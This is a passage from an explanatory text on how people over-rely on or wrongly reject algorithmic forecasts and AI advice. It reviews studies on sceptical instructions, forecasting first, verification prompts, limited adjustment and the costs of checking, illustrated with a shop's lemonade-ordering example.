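Scores were so close to five that the experiment left little room for improvement. People who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49, but they may just have been more careful or more able. The score also combines the two errors, since a participant could lose a point either by believing an inflated rating or by rejecting a good applicant whom the dashboard had rated correctly. The warning most clearly affected satisfaction, and that effect could do harm if people who check a lot and find nothing become surer that nothing is wrong.

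Peters and Scharlau (2025) counted the two errors separately in *Interacting with fallible AI*. 131 people, at Paderborn University and online, sorted either geometric shapes into two types or images into real and AI-generated ones. They did this alone first, and later repeated it with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 trials, before returning to 90%.

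Before seeing any advice, one group read that the AI performed well, that it might make some errors and that they should use its advice. The other group also read that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition could help them spot the rest, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The table counts advice as accepted if the person's final answer matched it. We can calculate d' and c from the average rates.

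| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46% | 44% |
| d' | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Response bias c | −0.49 | −0.45 |

The instruction hardly changed anything. It did not make people better at telling correct advice from wrong, and it barely moved their acceptance threshold. A more detailed analysis compared each person's results with and without advice. It found that the sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice, with no clear evidence that it lost less from wrong advice. Performance fell in both groups when the advice deteriorated, and recovered when the advice did. (The paper's abstract and its discussion disagree about whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse, so its trust ratings are hard to use.)

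Participants read the instruction once and then judged 216 images, so they may have forgotten it. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance on a language model. A visible reminder may work better than an instruction people read beforehand. But a reminder that never changes can't show which outputs are wrong, so it can help people find errors only if it prompts them to check information that can. Participants in the personnel experiment could get such information with one click, while those in the image experiment had only the image and their own judgement, which had not changed.

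### Making one's own forecast first

Managers who write down their own forecast before seeing the program's have an independent number to compare with it, even if the program displays no extra information. For example, a program might forecast sales of 500 bottles because it doesn't account for a two-for-one offer. A manager who knows about the offer and expects to sell 700 has reason to ask what the program left out. A manager who has forgotten the offer will expect about 500 and find the forecast reassuring. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal only if the user and the tool tend to make different mistakes.

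In the apartment experiments, the harm from showing people the model's formula disappeared when they estimated all the prices before seeing the model. But people who commit to an estimate first may cling to it, replacing gullibility errors with incredulity errors. This is a problem when the tool is usually more accurate than the user, because the user is then wrong in most disagreements.

Everyone in the dot experiment guessed before seeing the algorithm's estimate, so the experiment did not test whether guessing first helps. But guessing first was not enough to keep people from moving toward a biased estimate. In the group without further information, final guesses were closer on average to the biased estimate than first guesses were in all 16 rounds. The first guesses were no longer independent by the second round, when they clustered around the algorithm's estimate for the first image.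 Likewise, a manager who has used the lemonade program for a year may write down a "personal" forecast that mostly repeats the program's usual output.

### Prompts that force a check

A program can require the manager to check something before it places an order. Asking whether anything next week, such as a special offer or a holiday, falls outside the model's data directs the manager to information that could reveal an error, whereas asking "Have you checked this forecast?" invites an automatic yes. If the manager finds nothing unusual, the more specific question gives them no new reason to reject a good forecast.

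Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Timing may also matter. According to Fröhlich and colleagues, Okamura and Yamada found that cues that appeared only when a system detected a problem with the user's trust could be more effective than a constant cue. People have less chance to get used to a cue that appears rarely.

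In other studies that Kupfer and colleagues cite, experiencing a system's errors during training made people rely on it less and check it more afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues therefore suggest planting errors in a working system and pointing them out to users who overlook them. This would give users feedback they would otherwise get late or not at all, but it would also make the tool look worse than it is. If a program makes one real error in 20 forecasts and its designers plant one more, users will see twice the true error rate and may start to reject good forecasts. The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones, or users will learn to look for the wrong kind of error.

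### Letting people adjust the forecast a little

Many people refuse to use a model that they cannot overrule, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether a little control would change this. Participants predicted students' ranks on a mathematics test or American states' ranks by number of airline passengers. Before starting, they chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or only on their own. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount.

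| Task | Participants in the study | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| States | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Students | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |

The size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. In the first study, people who could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7 on average. In both studies with students, people who had the option to adjust were more accurate because more of them used the model. The evidence from the states was similar but weaker.

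The limits designers place on changes also affect accuracy. In the study of states, another group could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. They chose the model just as often, at 77%, but were no more accurate than people who could not change the model's forecasts, partly because they made larger changes.

Letting people make limited adjustments to a good tool's forecasts reduces incredulity errors. Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's willingness to use the model and their overall accuracy, but not whether they adjusted the worst forecasts most. In their fourth study, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were less likely to lose confidence in it after it made mistakes. This helps when the model is good, but it could also lead people to keep relying on a poor one.

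A tight limit on changes to forecasts can also make detection useless. If the shop's manager can change a forecast by no more than 5%, then even if she knows about the offer, she can raise an order of 500 bottles only to 525. The shop still acts on a bad forecast, even though the manager wasn't gullible. It could avoid this by keeping the limit for ordinary weeks and lifting it whenever the notice about promotions appears.

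### Errors that leave no trace

Suppose there is no offer, but a burst pipe closes a rival shop on Thursday and its customers buy 300 extra bottles of lemonade. When the manager placed the order on Sunday, nothing on the screen or anywhere else distinguished this week from a normal one. No display could have revealed the error, and the reason is mathematical. Information changes the odds that a forecast is bad according to this rule:

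odds after seeing the information = odds before × (chance of seeing it with a bad forecast / chance of seeing it with a good one)

In the shop with 100 products, the notice about promotions appears beside 8 of the 20 bad forecasts (40%) and 2 of the 80 good ones (2.5%), a ratio of 16. When the notice appears, the odds that a forecast is bad rise from 1:4 to 4:1 (from 20% to 80% probability). If the manager would see the same things whether a forecast was good or bad, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. Any rule for accepting forecasts will then accept the same share of good and bad ones, so d' is zero. In that case, a new layout or a stern warning can change how many forecasts the manager accepts, but not how well the manager tells good ones from bad.

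Sometimes the evidence that a forecast is wrong lies outside the tool's data, so its display cannot show it. If the program has no data about promotions and nobody has entered the current offer, the only evidence may be a poster in the shop window. Asking the manager a question can bring out what they know about the offer. When there is no evidence of an error, a realistic range can still help the manager prepare, perhaps by keeping some spare stock, though this protects the shop from a bad forecast without helping anyone detect it.

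### What checking costs

In the personnel experiment, people given only the basic description spent about 310 seconds on the applicants' pages for the first job, or roughly half a minute per applicant. People warned about errors spent about 230 seconds. For the second job, the totals were about 344 and 337 seconds, respectively. The warned group opened more pages but did not spend more time on them overall, so they probably read each one more quickly.

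A check is worth making if the chance that it finds a correctable error, multiplied by the saving from correcting it, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes a shop manager five minutes, the manager's time costs £20 an hour, and correcting a bad forecast saves £30. Each check then costs about £1.67.

| | Forecasts with a notice | Forecasts without a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 10 | 90 |
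| Bad forecasts | 8 | 12 |
| Bad forecasts that a check can reveal | 8 | 4 |
| Time to check them all | 50 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Cost of checking | about £17 | £150 |
| Saving | £240 | £120 |

The manager should check the ten forecasts that have a notice and accept the rest, even though 12 of the rest are bad. Eight of those 12 show no sign of being wrong, so the manager could spend the whole day checking and still accept them.

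Checks can also create errors. If the manager wrongly "corrects" one in 20 of the 78 good forecasts that have no notice, checking will spoil about four of them, as many as the bad forecasts it repairs. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because a hurried manager is more likely to mistake an unusual forecast for a wrong one. Checking is more worthwhile when a bad order would cost more. If it would cost £200, a check with a 4% chance of finding an error is worth £8, which easily justifies five minutes of the manager's time.
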